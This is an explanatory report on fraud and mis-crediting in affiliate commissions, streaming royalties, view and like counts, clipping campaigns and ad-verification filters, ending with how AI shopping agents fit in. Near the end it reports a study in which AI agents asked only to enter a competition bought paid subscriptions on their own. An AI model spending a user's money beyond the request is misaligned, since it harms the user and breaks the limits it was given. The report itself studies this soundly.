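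The creators returned to court in January 2026 with the terms of their contracts and two test purchases. In both, their expert followed the same creator's link to the computer maker Dell and bought something. The creator received a commission for the purchase made without Honey, but not for the one in which the expert clicked on Honey's pop-up. On 22 June 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California let all seven claims go ahead. PayPal had objected that many purchases would never have happened without Honey's coupons. The judge accepted that this might be true, but said it affected the size of any damages, not whether the creators could sue.

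Judge Freeman has not decided whether the allegations are true. As of 29 July 2026, there was no settlement and the court had not certified a class (Levine, 2025, *PayPal Honey Affiliate Lawsuit*, since updated). Courts also disagree on part of the law. In March 2026, a federal court in New York dismissed computer-fraud claims against a similar extension, RetailMeNot, because shoppers had to engage with it before it could replace anyone's ID. Judge Freeman found that the creators had alleged no such consent in Honey's case.

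Another extension, Phia, provides rare evidence of how many clicks software can add. Edelman found that Phia's iPhone version had been loading affiliate links that nobody clicked. In November 2025 it started doing so when shoppers closed its window, and in December it added a feature called "auto_drop", which needed no action from the shopper. Phia called the problem a bug and blamed a recent release. Edelman used data from a service that tracks shopping sessions to examine those in which a Phia user reached a cart. Before November, fewer than 10 per cent of these sessions included an affiliate click. The share then rose above 50 per cent, at times reaching 80, and fell back below 10 once Phia switched both features off.

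An AI agent that shops for its user is in the same position as Honey because it handles the checkout. Under a last-click rule, it could claim credit for nearly every sale it completes, including those a reviewer brought about. If the agent read the review and the user never opened the page, there may not even be a click to credit to the reviewer. Meta plans to charge businesses when Muse has helped them complete a sale, and it will need some rule for such cases.

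### Who should police the affiliates?

A merchant can have its own staff decide which affiliates to admit and expel, hire a specialist firm that manages programmes for several merchants, or leave the decisions to the affiliate network. Edelman and Brandi studied whether this choice affected fraud. In February and March 2012 they used software that browsed the web as shoppers would, loading more than two million pages, to look for fraud against 4,523 merchants on the three largest American networks. They found 18,264 instances, affecting just over half of the merchants.

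Edelman and Brandi separated clear violations from borderline practices. Adware and cookie stuffing were clear violations because standard contracts forbade them. The borderline practices were typosquatting and "loyalty" software. In typosquatting, an affiliate registers a misspelling of the merchant's web address and redirects anyone who mistypes it. The "loyalty" software claims a commission when its user goes straight to the merchant's site. Edelman and Brandi think both are bad for merchants, but some people in the trade defend the practices.

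Borderline practices were more common in programmes run by networks than in those run by the merchants' own staff. The difference was about 38 per cent, if the published coefficients are on the logarithmic scale usual for this kind of regression. It came from typosquatting, as loyalty software showed no clear difference. Clear violations were about 22 per cent less common in the network-run programmes, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence is better for particular kinds of fraud, with about 31 per cent less adware in programmes run by networks and about 44 per cent less cookie stuffing in those run by specialist firms.

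Merchants chose their own arrangements, so something else about them might explain these differences. Edelman and Brandi argue that this is unlikely, because few merchants were thinking about fraud when they chose. The researchers also couldn't tell who ran 38 per cent of the programmes, and they had no figures for how much each affiliate earned, so a small cheat could count as much as a large one like Hogan.

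They attribute this to outsiders knowing more but having less incentive to stop fraud. A network sees what an affiliate does across every merchant it works with, which helps it spot adware. But the network also earns more when merchants pay more in commissions. In their example, a network charges 30 per cent of commissions for tracking sales and another 20 per cent for managing the programme. Each extra dollar of commission brings the network 50 cents, whether or not the affiliate earned it. A specialist firm that charges 20 per cent for management gets 20 cents. An employee on a flat salary gets nothing, although a bonus for growing the programme would change that.

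A network has a further reason to be lenient with affiliates that cheat. Edelman and Brandi's *Measuring and Managing Online Affiliate Fraud* considers a network that receives proof that an affiliate has cheated a particular merchant. Expelling the affiliate would protect the network's other merchants, but the network would lose its fees on all of that affiliate's sales. Many networks remove the affiliate only from the programme of the merchant it cheated.

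The fear of losing merchants restrains the networks. After the Hogan affair, eBay ended its seven-year relationship with Commission Junction. A merchant is much less likely to leave over a practice that half the trade considers acceptable, which would explain why the networks in the study did worse on the borderline cases.

The networks' treatment of Honey fits this account fairly well. Rakuten expelled it on 12 January 2026, and within ten days Impact and Awin, two other networks, had imposed lesser penalties. Edelman predicted then that the expulsion wouldn't last, because it reduced Rakuten's own revenue. Honey was back by 6 May, after adopting new software to follow the stand-down rule, according to PPC Land. Honey still lost about 7,000 of its 35,000 partner merchants over the scandal between December 2024 and August 2026, according to a researcher's count that MegaLag published.

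### Counting only the extra sales

A merchant can overpay even when every affiliate follows the rules, because an honest coupon extension may show its offers mainly to people who were already about to buy. The merchant therefore has to measure incrementality, the number of sales that would not have happened without the offer. The usual method is a holdout experiment, which withholds the offer from a random group of shoppers.

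Suppose a shop pays an affiliate $8 for each sale credited to it. The shop randomly divides 20,000 visitors into two equal groups and blocks the affiliate's offers for one of them. The group that sees the offers makes 1,000 purchases, all credited to the affiliate, so the shop pays $8,000 in commission. The other group makes 900 purchases. The offers therefore produced only 100 extra sales, and the shop paid $80 in commission for each. If the shop makes $30 on a sale before commission, it appears to earn $22 on each credited sale, but it spent $8,000 to gain $3,000 from the extra sales.

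For the test to work, the shop has to stop the offers from appearing. If it only refuses to pay for half of them, shoppers in both groups will still see the coupons and behave the same way. It also has to compare all the visitors in each group, including those who bought nothing, because people who click on offers tend to be keener to buy already. The shop should choose the groups itself and keep the choice secret, because an affiliate that can recognise a test may behave well until it is over.

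Some affiliates are hard to test with a holdout. A shop can't hide a blogger's review from a random half of the blog's readers, though it might compare products or regions with and without reviews. A holdout also doesn't settle how to divide the credit. If a shopper buys a camera only after both reading a review and receiving a coupon, withholding either one loses the sale. A shop that tested the two separately would credit the whole sale to the reviewer and again to the coupon site, and it can't pay both in full.

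eBay also used experiments to check its own search advertising. The economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found that the short-term benefits were much lower than conventional estimates suggested, and that ads shown to people searching for a brand name brought no benefit at all, as Edelman and Brandi summarise the results. Someone who types "eBay" into a search engine is probably on the way there already, and can click on the ordinary search result if there is no ad. No one had to cheat for this money to go to waste.

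The main drawback of holdouts is that they need many people. In the example above, chance alone could easily move the difference between the groups by 80 sales in either direction. The 95 per cent confidence interval for extra sales runs from about 19 to 181, so each one could have cost anywhere from $44 to $430. Narrowing the margin of error from about 80 per cent of the estimate to 10 per cent would take 66 times as many visitors, or about 1.3 million.

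Measuring money is harder than counting sales, because a few customers spend far more than the rest. Suppose customers spend $10 each on average, with a standard deviation of $100, and an advertisement costs 10 cents per person. If half of each extra dollar is profit, the ad has to raise average spending by 20 cents to pay for itself. The margin of error on the difference between two groups of n people is

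1.96 × $100 × √(2/n)

To get this down to 10 cents, the merchant needs about 7.7 million people in each group. The economists Randall Lewis and Justin Rao showed with real advertising campaigns that even very large experiments can leave an advertiser unsure whether its ads made money.

A small buyer has almost no chance of telling a useful affiliate from a worthless one on its own. If an AI agent ran the first experiment with 50 credited sales instead of 1,000, it would estimate 5 extra sales, give or take 18. It would have to pool its results with those of many other buyers to tell the difference.

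## What happens when creators are paid by views, plays and followers?

Musicians and video makers often have no sales to measure, so the firms that pay them measure their audience instead. A sponsor or platform may pay a fixed rate, such as $1 per thousand views, in which case it loses money to fake views. A platform may instead divide a share of its revenue among creators in proportion to their plays, as music streaming services generally do. Fake plays then mostly take money from other creators.

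### Sharing a pool with a faker

Suppose a music service has $1,000,000 to share out for a month in which its listeners play 100 million songs. Each play earns one cent. If somebody adds 5 million fake plays, the service splits the same $1,000,000 across 105 million plays. The faker receives 5/105 of the pool, or about $47,600, and everyone else together receives that much less. A musician with a million real plays gets $9,524 instead of $10,000. If the service had promised a fixed cent per play, the same fakes would have earned $50,000, all of it from the service.

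The musician in this example is unlikely to notice a loss of under 5 per cent, and has no listening records to trace it. The service has the records, but it pays the same total in royalties whether or not it looks for fake plays. It may still want to look for them to keep musicians and record labels happy.

CMU's *American man pleads guilty to multi million dollar streaming fraud* points out that a pool can also pay a faker more than the fake listeners' subscriptions cost. A subscriber who plays 500 songs a month and a bot that plays 19,000 may pay the same fee, but the bot directs 38 times as much of the pool. If the service divided each subscriber's fee only among the songs that subscriber played, a paid bot account could never earn more than its own fee.

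### The case against Michael Smith

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, ran such a scheme from about 2017 to 2024. The details come from the indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (US Department of Justice, 2024). Smith later pleaded guilty to one of its three counts, so no trial has tested all of those details.

In October 2017 Smith emailed himself an estimate of his earnings. He had 52 cloud-computing accounts, each running 20 bot accounts on the streaming services, for a total of 1,040 bots. Playing around the clock, each bot could stream about 636 songs a day. At half a cent per play, the bots would earn $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. Each would earn roughly $95 a month. Smith signed the bots up for family plans to reduce subscription costs, and paid with debit cards issued in invented names.

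Smith's main difficulty was finding enough songs. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote to an associate in May 2019. By then the head of an AI music company was supplying him with thousands of songs a week, under a contract that paid the company the greater of $2,000 a month or 15 per cent of the streaming revenue. Smith eventually had hundreds of thousands of songs. Spread over 200,000 songs, the daily plays he estimated in 2017 would come to about three per song, too few for any one to stand out.

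The industry did notice signs of Smith's fraud. In March 2018 a distributor, one of the firms that deliver music to the streaming services, told him that one of his songs showed signs of streaming abuse. In October it told him that several services had reported him and that it planned to withdraw all his releases. Five months later a streaming service accused him of fraud in a message to another distributor. Smith denied everything and demanded proof. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, a non-profit body that pays songwriters, did not stop his royalties until spring 2023. His bots produced 80.9 million streams in a single month that year, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). That works out to about four times the daily rate he had estimated in 2017.

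On 19 March 2026, Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. Curcio (2026) reports in *North Carolina Man Pleads Guilty in $8 Million AI Streaming Fraud Case* that he agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, the amount prosecutors said he had obtained. The indictment had put that amount at more than $10 million, and Smith had boasted in an email of making $12 million from over 4 billion streams since 2019, or about 0.3 cents per stream. On 6 October 2026, Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Cooke (2026) writes in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that prosecutors had wanted a sentence closer to four years.

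### What video sites counted and what they billed

When a video site shares advertising revenue with uploaders, an advertiser can end up paying for fake views. Marciel, Cuevas and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the Detection of View Fraud in Video Content Portals*, tested how five sites handled such views. They uploaded videos with random characters as names, so that hardly anyone else would find them, and had a program play each one 100, 400 or 500 times a day from a single internet address. These views should have been easy to catch, because in millions of YouTube sessions recorded at a residential internet provider, no address had played one video more than 100 times in a day.

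YouTube left all the fake views out of its public count. Vimeo, Myvideo.de and TV UOL caught fewer than 5 per cent of them. Dailymotion counted almost all of them when there were 100 a day, and 85 per cent when there were 500 a day.

YouTube and Dailymotion also kept a separate count of the views that earned advertising money. To test it, the researchers reduced the program to 20 views a day for 20 days and made it watch every advertisement to the end. Dailymotion was somewhat stricter with its paid count, which included 72 per cent of the fake views, compared with 97 per cent for its public count. YouTube included only 7 per cent of the fake views in its public count but 82 per cent in its paid count.

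YouTube could evidently recognise most of these views, because it had left them out of the public count. The researchers saw no change in the figures after more than 11 months, so YouTube apparently did not correct the paid count later.

The paid count came from the uploader's dashboard, so it doesn't prove that any advertiser was charged. Marciel and colleagues therefore bought ads on their own videos and generated the fake views themselves. On two videos, Google charged them €5.65 for 91 fake views of the ad, while the public count rose by only 25. More than eight months later, they had received no refund. On two other videos, YouTube detected the fake views, suspended the uploader's account and refunded €4.85.

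This billing test was tiny, and the researchers had to bid at least 200 times the recommended price before their ads would run. It shows that an advertiser could pay for views that YouTube had excluded from its public count, but not how often that happened. YouTube told the researchers that it accepted their results as valid. The sites may well have changed their systems in the decade since.

### Buying likes and followers

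Creators are rarely paid for likes and followers directly, but sponsors use them to judge the size of a creator's audience. *Paying for Likes?* (De Cristofaro, Friedman and colleagues, 2014) cites estimates that one Facebook like is worth anywhere from $3.60 to $214.81 to a business. The researchers bought likes for as little as 1.5 cents each.

They set up 13 empty Facebook pages called "Virtual Electricity", each with a description asking people not to like it. They promoted five through Facebook's own advertising and ordered 1,000 likes for each of the other eight from four "like farms", which are firms that sell likes. The farms charged $14.99 to $70 per thousand for likes from anywhere in the world, and $59.95 to $190 for American ones. Two orders produced nothing, although the researchers had paid in advance. The rest brought 4,453 likes, and the Facebook ads brought 1,769. (The 2014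 paper gives a slightly higher total for the farms, but its own table adds up to 4,453, the figure in the follow-up, *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (2017).)

Most of the farms made little effort to hide. One delivered more than 700 likes within four hours. Another sent mostly Turkish profiles, even for the order that specified Americans. BoostLikes, the most expensive farm, was more careful. It delivered its American likes gradually over 15 days, from accounts with many friends. Those accounts had typically liked 63 pages, compared with 34 for an ordinary user and well over a thousand for accounts from the other farms. A month later, Facebook had closed one BoostLikes account and 73 from the other three farms, less than 2 per cent of all the accounts involved.

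The likes from Facebook's own ads also looked odd. When the researchers advertised worldwide, 96 per cent of the likes came from India. People who responded to the ads had typically liked 600 to 1,000 pages. One possible explanation is that fake accounts click on ordinary ads to disguise their paid work, though De Cristofaro and colleagues found no direct evidence that these accounts came from farms. The researchers had also designed their pages to put real people off, so the result doesn't show that Facebook advertising in general attracts fake accounts.

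A much larger test comes from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, which has bought fake engagement nearly every year since 2019 to see how much of it the platforms remove. For the latest edition, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts bought views, likes, shares, comments and followers for 126 posts on seven platforms in autumn 2025. They identified about 30,000 fake accounts that supplied this engagement. The table shows how many of those accounts were gone after five weeks and how much of the engagement was gone after four weeks.

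| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Fake engagement removed |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 30% |
| X | 82% | 57% |
| YouTube | 55% | 44% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 0% |
| Facebook | 39% | 21% |
| Instagram | 22% | 16% |
| TikTok | 4% | 17% or 32% |

On average, the platforms removed half of the fake accounts, up from 13 per cent in 2024, but closing an account often left its likes and views in place. Bluesky closed more than half of the accounts without removing any of their engagement. Anyone who paid based on engagement counts a month later would still have paid for the fake likes and views. The published report gives two different figures for TikTok's engagement.

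### Paying strangers to post clips

Many sponsors now pay directly for views through "clipping" campaigns. A clipper cuts a short, catchy piece from a podcast, game or film, posts it on several platforms, and earns a fixed rate for the views. Streams Charts' *Manufactured virality* traces clipping to fans who shared highlights of live streams for fun, until streamers began paying for them.

Michigan Public's *The clipping economy* (2026) describes marketplaces such as Content Rewards and Vyro, where agencies advertise campaigns that pay for clips by the view. One agency offered $1 per thousand views for clips of baseball games, an AI start-up offered $25, and the prediction market Polymarket offered 50 cents. The YouTube star MrBeast paid the same rate as Polymarket in one campaign, $50 per 100,000 views, according to Bloomberg's *Paid Armies of 'Clippers' Boost Internet Stars Like MrBeast*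 (2025). One organiser, Emrah Bayraktar, runs a network of 40,000 freelance clippers and says their average age is between 16 and 24.

All of these sponsors offered far more than YouTube pays the makers of Shorts, its short videos. Everything-PR's *TikTok vs Reels vs Shorts* (2026) estimates that Shorts earn 3 to 10 cents per thousand views. TikTok pays $0.40 to $1.00, about as much as every sponsor here except the AI start-up, but only for "qualified views", which must meet TikTok's conditions. A sponsor who pays by the view count shown beside the video applies no such conditions unless the contract adds them.

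Fake views are cheap compared with what sponsors pay. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that €10 would buy 156,000 views on X. At 50 cents per thousand, a clipper could bill a sponsor $78 for them. If X removed 57 per cent of the views before the sponsor looked, as it did with purchased engagement overall, the rest would still bring in about $34. The clipper would therefore make a profit, provided that the campaign accepted views on X and the sponsor checked nothing else.

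Most campaigns cap their total spending, so a fixed rate works partly like a pool. Polymarket's budget was $70,000, enough for 140 million views. If 14 million of those were fake, the fakers would take $7,000 and the money would run out after 126 million real views. The sponsor would get less publicity than it paid for, and honest clippers whose videos became popular late would earn nothing.

Neither Michigan Public nor Bloomberg gives a figure for how many clip views are fake, but buyers worry about them. The marketing agency 3rd and Lamar (2026) advises sponsors to set minimum levels of views and engagement, and to ask clippers for their channels' private statistics. It says the platforms' algorithms typically don't spread videos with bot views, so these videos get few views beyond those their owners bought. This limits the damage to a sponsor's reputation, but the sponsor still pays for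 the bought views because the clipper bills for them.

Fake viewers can also attract real ones. Digiday explains that the live-streaming site Twitch favours streams with many viewers when choosing what to show on its home page, so some streamers buy bot viewers in the hope of appearing there. A sponsor who later looked at such a stream might find real viewers whom the bots had helped to attract.

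Even real views may be worth little to the sponsor. Ed Elson, who co-hosts a business podcast, told Michigan Public that strangers had stopped him in the street to say they loved his clips but didn't listen to the podcast. That would please someone who pays for clips in order to become well known, but not someone who wants more listeners, even though the view count would be the same.

The platforms both encourage clips and try to limit them. In October 2026 YouTube was testing a monthly bonus for selected creators who upload Shorts regularly, with extra money for views (Net Influencer, *YouTube Pilots Monthly Shorts Bonus Program Tied To Upload Consistency And Views*, 2026). The same month it reduced the reach of copied videos (Rijo, *Re-uploaded Shorts lose reach as YouTube favours original clips*, 2026). Clippers who post the same moment dozens of times will presumably find it harder to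 get real views and could be more tempted by fake ones.

### What would an agent paying creators see?

The buyers in all of these studies and news reports were people or firms, but an agent that paid creators would start with the same public numbers. Suppose a company gives an agent $1,000 to pay clippers $1 per thousand views, and a clipper sends a link to a video with 200,000 views and asks for $200. The agent can read the view count, the likes, the comments and the clipper's follower count. It might flag a video with 200,000 views and three likes, but the shops that sell views also sell likes and comments.

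The agent could ask for the clipper's private statistics, as 3rd and Lamar advise. If the clipper sends a screen recording of them, they can edit the page before recording it. If the platform lets the clipper give the agent direct access, the numbers are at least the platform's own, but the agent still can't tell which of the platform's counts is more reliable. In tests by Marciel and colleagues, YouTube's public count included far fewer fake views than its paid count, while on Dailymotion the paid count included fewer.

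YouTube's view count often started high and fell after a few days. When the researchers used an internet address that had never connected to YouTube before, YouTube took 12 days to start discounting views from that address. An agent that paid within minutes, as agents do when they buy data, would pay based on the count before YouTube made any of these corrections.

An agent can examine the named accounts behind likes and comments, although many will be private. Only the platform can see which accounts and internet addresses produced a video's views, whether the same ones also watched the videos of a thousand other customers, and how many views it has already thrown out. In Smith's case, anyone could see that each of his songs had a modest number of plays, but only the streaming services could see the bot accounts playing music day and night.

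An agent with doubts about a video could report it, but the platforms have been slow to act on reports. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reported a sample of the fake accounts they had paid for, and five days later no platform had removed more than a quarter of the reported accounts. Only TikTok agreed to discuss the findings, and it removed the fake activity only from the posts the researchers showed it.

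## How well do checks on traffic work when honest visitors can be bots too?

Few advertisers examine visits one by one. The ad platform, or a verification firm the advertiser hires, first filters out invalid traffic, the industry's term for views and clicks that nobody should bill for. The term covers harmless software as well as fraud. For example, a search engine's crawler loads a page to index it, not to make money from ads, but the advertiser still gains nothing by showing it an ad. Filters could therefore treat all bots alike until people began using AI agents to shop for them.

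### How a filter works

The main standard for filtering comes from the Media Rating Council, an American industry body that accredits audience measurement. Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, an audit from March 2025, quotes the council's definitions. "General invalid traffic" is whatever a firm can find with lists and simple rules. Every browser sends a short description of itself, called a user agent, when it requests a page, and well-behaved bots identify themselves as bots in theirs. The trade group IAB Tech Lab publishes a list of these bots' user agents that filters can check against. Other lists contain the internet addresses of data centres, where many servers run but hardly anyone browses the web.

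"Sophisticated invalid traffic" is harder to find because the software behind it imitates a person. Neither list would have caught the clicks that ZeroAccess sent from infected home computers. To detect such traffic, a firm has to study behaviour, such as the order of a visitor's actions or an unusual number of clicks from one place.

Google's *Description of Methodology* estimates that about 80 per cent of the invalid clicks it finds are of the general kind. The figure is 18 per cent for views of skippable video ads, because advertisers pay for those only when someone watches for 30 seconds (or to the end of a shorter ad) or clicks, and a simple crawler rarely does either. These are shares of what Google caught, so they don't show how much it missed. Google concedes that it is "unlikely that all invalid traffic can be identified", because no one can always know a user's identity or intent.

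A filter can act before the advertiser bids for the space, so that the ad never runs, or after the ad has appeared, so that the advertiser isn't charged for it. Google mostly filters afterwards. It serves the ad as usual, gives the visitor no sign that anything is wrong, and later removes the view or click from the bill. It has historically blocked fewer than 2 per cent of ad requests.

Filtering out bot traffic after an ad appears makes it harder for bot owners to learn how to evade the filter. If a bot stops receiving ads, its owner can tell that the filter noticed it and change one feature at a time, such as the browser version or scrolling speed, until the ads come back. For this reason, the Media Rating Council's *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) requires filtering after the ad appears and advises caution about blocking beforehand. Filtering afterward means that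 the final figures arrive later. Google's click figures can change until it freezes them at the end of the month, and it may still give credits after that. An agent that paid daily would therefore pay too early, as it would with YouTube's view counts.

### What accreditation covers

Firms volunteer for the council's accreditation. Independent accountants then audit them every year, inspecting code and testing the filters on live traffic. According to Adalytics, firms pay for their own audits, which can cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

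Accredited firms have to filter general invalid traffic. Accreditation for sophisticated invalid traffic (SIVT) is optional, and even firms that have it don't need to find everything. The Media Rating Council itself thinks it "very likely a material amount of SIVT goes undetected".

Accreditation also applies to particular metrics, not whole companies. Google has it for clicks on search and display ads and for several counts of video ads, but not for YouTube's public view count, which a sponsor sees when a clipper asks for money. The council doesn't examine billing either, so its auditors can confirm that a firm labelled a visit as a bot without learning whether the advertiser paid for it, a gap that mattered in 2025.

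### Ads served to bots that announced themselves

Adalytics, a firm that analyses where ads appear, published its audit on 28 March 2025. Some of its clients had been paying millions of dollars a year to keep their ads away from bots, but then found openly declared bots in their records. In some cases the bot reportedly belonged to the verification firm they were paying.

Adalytics obtained the records of three crawlers that archive or scan web pages for research and security. The crawlers had saved what they received from more than two million websites over seven years, including the ads. Adalytics therefore knew that every ad in those records had gone to a bot. One of the three, HTTP Archive, identifies itself as a bot and has been on the industry's list since 2013.

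Bots had been served ads for thousands of brands. Google had served ads for healthcare.gov, the American government's health insurance site, to bots running in Google's own data centres. Declared bots had been served US Navy ads, even though the ads' code referred to a bot-avoidance service from DoubleVerify, one of the largest verification firms. Its rival Integral Ad Science supplies publishers with a tool that labelled 17 per cent of visits by declared bots and 77 per cent of visits by undeclared bots as human. The tool sometimes labelled the same visit as both human and a bot.

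None of the crawlers was trying to make money from ads, so the audit tested filters against some of the easiest bots to recognise and couldn't show how much fraud there was. The crawlers' records also couldn't show which ads the advertisers had paid for. Adalytics said some clients' logs and invoices suggested that advertisers had paid for some of them, but it warned readers against drawing conclusions about scale or blame.

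DoubleVerify (2025) answered that it removes such visits from the billable count after the ad has run, as the standard requires. It reviewed the report's 115 examples and said it had correctly detected every one it could check. It could check at most 53, because it found no sign of its own service in the other 62 and counted only those for which it still held full data. It also objected that more than 90 per cent of the examples came from URLScan, a security crawler that deliberately doesn't announce itself. By its own figures, declared bots account for less than 1 per cent of automated ad purchases without its filter and less than 0.03 per cent with it.

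The Media Rating Council took much the same view. It explained that a verification firm can supply a list of known bots, but the platform that buys or sells the space decides whether to consult it. An ad served to a bot therefore doesn't prove the verifier missed the bot. But the council also disclosed that it had never audited the Integral Ad Science publisher tool and hadn't checked the report's examples one by one. It suggested that the verification firms, which probably still had the records, share them with their clients and perhaps the public.

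AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics. What Went Wrong?* gathered other explanations from more than a dozen industry insiders, most of them anonymous. Some pointed out that platforms don't have to pass on a visitor's user agent, so a filter that runs before the sale may never receive the word that identifies the bot. Others thought firms hesitate to block data-centre addresses because people who use a VPN, a service that hides their location, also appear to come from there. A former employee of Integral Ad Science claimed that the company had run its bot detection on only half of the traffic. The council says that none of the services it accredits for invalid traffic uses sampling.

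The audit is good evidence that platforms showed ads to obvious bots for years, but much weaker evidence that advertisers paid for those ads. Matching the crawlers' visits to the advertisers' invoices would show whether they did, but neither side has published such a comparison.

### The lawsuits

DoubleVerify sued Adalytics in May 2025 for false advertising and defamation. Adalytics called the case a "textbook effort by a large corporation" to suppress criticism (MediaPost, *Adalytics Asks Judge To Toss DoubleVerify Suit*). It also argued that its report never stated or implied that DoubleVerify's customers had paid for specific ads shown to bots (MediaPost, *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules*).

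On 27 April 2026 Judge Theodore Chuang, of the federal court in Maryland, let most of the case go ahead. Tushnet (2026) explains in *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor’s disparagement claims against competitor* that few of the disputed statements were literally false. DoubleVerify says its filter stops 99 per cent of general invalid traffic before the sale, so by its own account some gets through. But the judge thought readers might take the passage about invoices to mean that DoubleVerify's customers were paying for bots. At this stage he had to assume that DoubleVerify's allegations were true, and he found those about Adalytics' intentions sufficient but not "overly compelling". He has not ruled on whether the audit was right.

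Shareholders have also sued DoubleVerify. The Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse lists a class action filed on 22 May 2025, and PPC Land's *DoubleVerify sued for allegedly not verifying its own claims* describes another suit, which accuses the company of overbilling customers for ads shown to declared bots. That complaint relies partly on the Adalytics audit, so it adds little independent evidence.

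### Who pays the verifier?

DoubleVerify charges most advertisers a fixed fee per thousand ads it measures. It took in $205.6 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *DoubleVerify halts earnings calls until its $13.60 Nielsen sale closes* (Rijo, 2026). About 57 per cent came from helping advertisers evaluate ad space before they buy it, which includes the filtering Adalytics had questioned. Another 9 per cent came from publishers and platforms that wanted their own ad space checked. Revenue from advertisers grew because the company measured 11 per cent more ads, even though its average fee fell by 2 per cent.

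This kind of fee doesn't reward a verifier for finding bots. Suppose an advertiser buys 10 million impressions a month and pays the verifier 5 cents per thousand. The verifier earns $500 whether it rejects 1 per cent of the impressions or 20 per cent. If the 20 per cent alarms the advertiser, who then buys only 8 million the next month, the fee drops to $400. The affiliate networks that Edelman and Brandi studied had a stronger conflict of interest because they took a percentage of commissions, but both kinds of firm earn more when the advertiser keeps buying.

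The verifier also risks much less than its customer. At $4 per thousand impressions, the ad space in this example costs 80 times as much as the check. Jay Friedman, who runs the ad agency Goodway Group, told AdExchanger that advertisers who complain get the verifier's fee back but not what they spent on ad space and data.

Verifiers do, however, have a reputational reason to catch bots. DoubleVerify alleged in court that the audit had damaged its share price and prompted worried calls from customers, so a public failure to catch bots can be expensive. But advertisers rarely find out about a miss, because they rely on the verifier to detect bots. In this case, it took a competitor with crawler records to raise the question.

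Rijo notes that in August 2026 another verifier, FouAnalytics, introduced a flat price of $2 million a year for unlimited checks. Under that plan, its income from a customer doesn't depend on how many ads the customer buys, though it still has to persuade the customer to renew.

### What agents do with ads

All of these filters rest on the assumption that a machine can't be a customer. In *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) tested what happens when the visitor is an AI agent with a task and a payment card. They built a working copy of the website of the Austrian newspaper *Tiroler Tageszeitung* and filled it with banners, videos, pop-ups and subscription offers. Three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all now well out of date, then made ten attempts at each of ten tasks, such as taking out a subscription or summarising the sports news.

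Four of the tasks could involve subscribing. In 120 attempts at these tasks, the agents clicked an "Order Now" ad at the bottom of the screen 79 times and the ordinary "Subscribe" link 40 times, and once an agent went straight to the subscription page's address. They never clicked the banners at the side, which led to the same place. These agents worked mainly from the page's code, and the banners were pictures with a link around them. Once the researchers added a button to the code of each banner, the agents clicked one, always the one on the left.

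The agents that clicked the "Order Now" ad wanted a subscription and meant to pay for it. But when the researchers removed the ad, the agents all used the "Subscribe" link instead, so the newspaper would have had the same customers without it. An advertiser paying by the click would have paid for 79 clicks from real buyers and probably gained nothing, much as eBay did when it bought search ads for its own name.

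A website that earns money per click could attract more agents by adding a button or a hidden label that no human visitor would notice. Nitu and colleagues recommend such labels to advertisers as good design. The labels may well help an agent find what its user wants, but they also let the website raise its click count without faking visits.

Even a completed sale may not be one the user wanted. Another task was to enter any competition the site was running. When entry required a paid subscription, the models from OpenAI and Anthropic bought one every time, and Google's did so in 70 per cent of runs. The users in these prompts had asked only to enter a competition. A real user might well have cancelled the subscription, but an affiliate paid on the day of the sale would already have received its commission.

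### How many agents are there, and who notices them?

Most available measurements come from firms that sell bot detection. DataDome, one such firm, sent ten kinds of test bot to the home pages of 21,491 popular websites in June 2026. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 65.3 per cent of the sites let all ten in without a challenge and 2.4 per cent stopped them all.

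This test measured whether websites keep bots out, not how well ad filters work. A site can let a bot in without charging the advertiser for its visit, which is roughly what the Media Rating Council prefers. The test does show that advertisers can't count on websites to block bots.

According to DataDome, people made 73.4 per cent of requests to its customers' sites between July 2025 and June 2026, and AI made 1.25 per cent. The AI category includes crawlers that gather text as well as agents that do tasks for users, and its traffic grew by 82 per cent over the period. Cloudflare, which also sells protection against bots, attributed 57.4 per cent of requests for web pages to bots of all kinds in one week of June 2026, about twice DataDome's figure for automated traffic. Rijo attributes most of the gap to where the two firms measure, since many of DataDome's customers use another service that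 removes some bots first. Neither firm's count of bots includes agents that it mistakes for people.

Such mistakes may be common. Resemble AI, which launched a detector in October 2026, compared it with six widely used tools on agents that disguised themselves. The six tools caught between 3.1 and 14.8 per cent of the agents, and Resemble's product caught at least 98.8 per cent. Rijo (2026), in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*, points out that the company did not disclose how many visits its test included or how often its detector mistakes a person for an agent.

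The missing error rate matters a great deal while agents are rare. Suppose 1,250 of 100,000 visitors are agents, and a detector catches 98.8 per cent of them, or 1,235. If it also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 98,750 people, or 1,975, about three in five flagged visitors would be human. A website that earned nothing from those people's visits could fairly complain.

### Is an agent's click invalid?

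Even if a platform could detect every agent, it would still have to decide how to treat them. Publir's *When Ad Exchanges Start Calling Agentic Traffic 'Invalid'*, a post by an advertising vendor, argues that the standards date from a time when nearly all non-human traffic was hostile, so billing could treat "non-human" and "fraudulent" as the same thing. But an assistant that compares prices for someone who intends to buy is acting for a real potential customer. A website that helps it make the sale has done what the advertiser wanted, and would lose its fee if the platform rejected the click as invalid.

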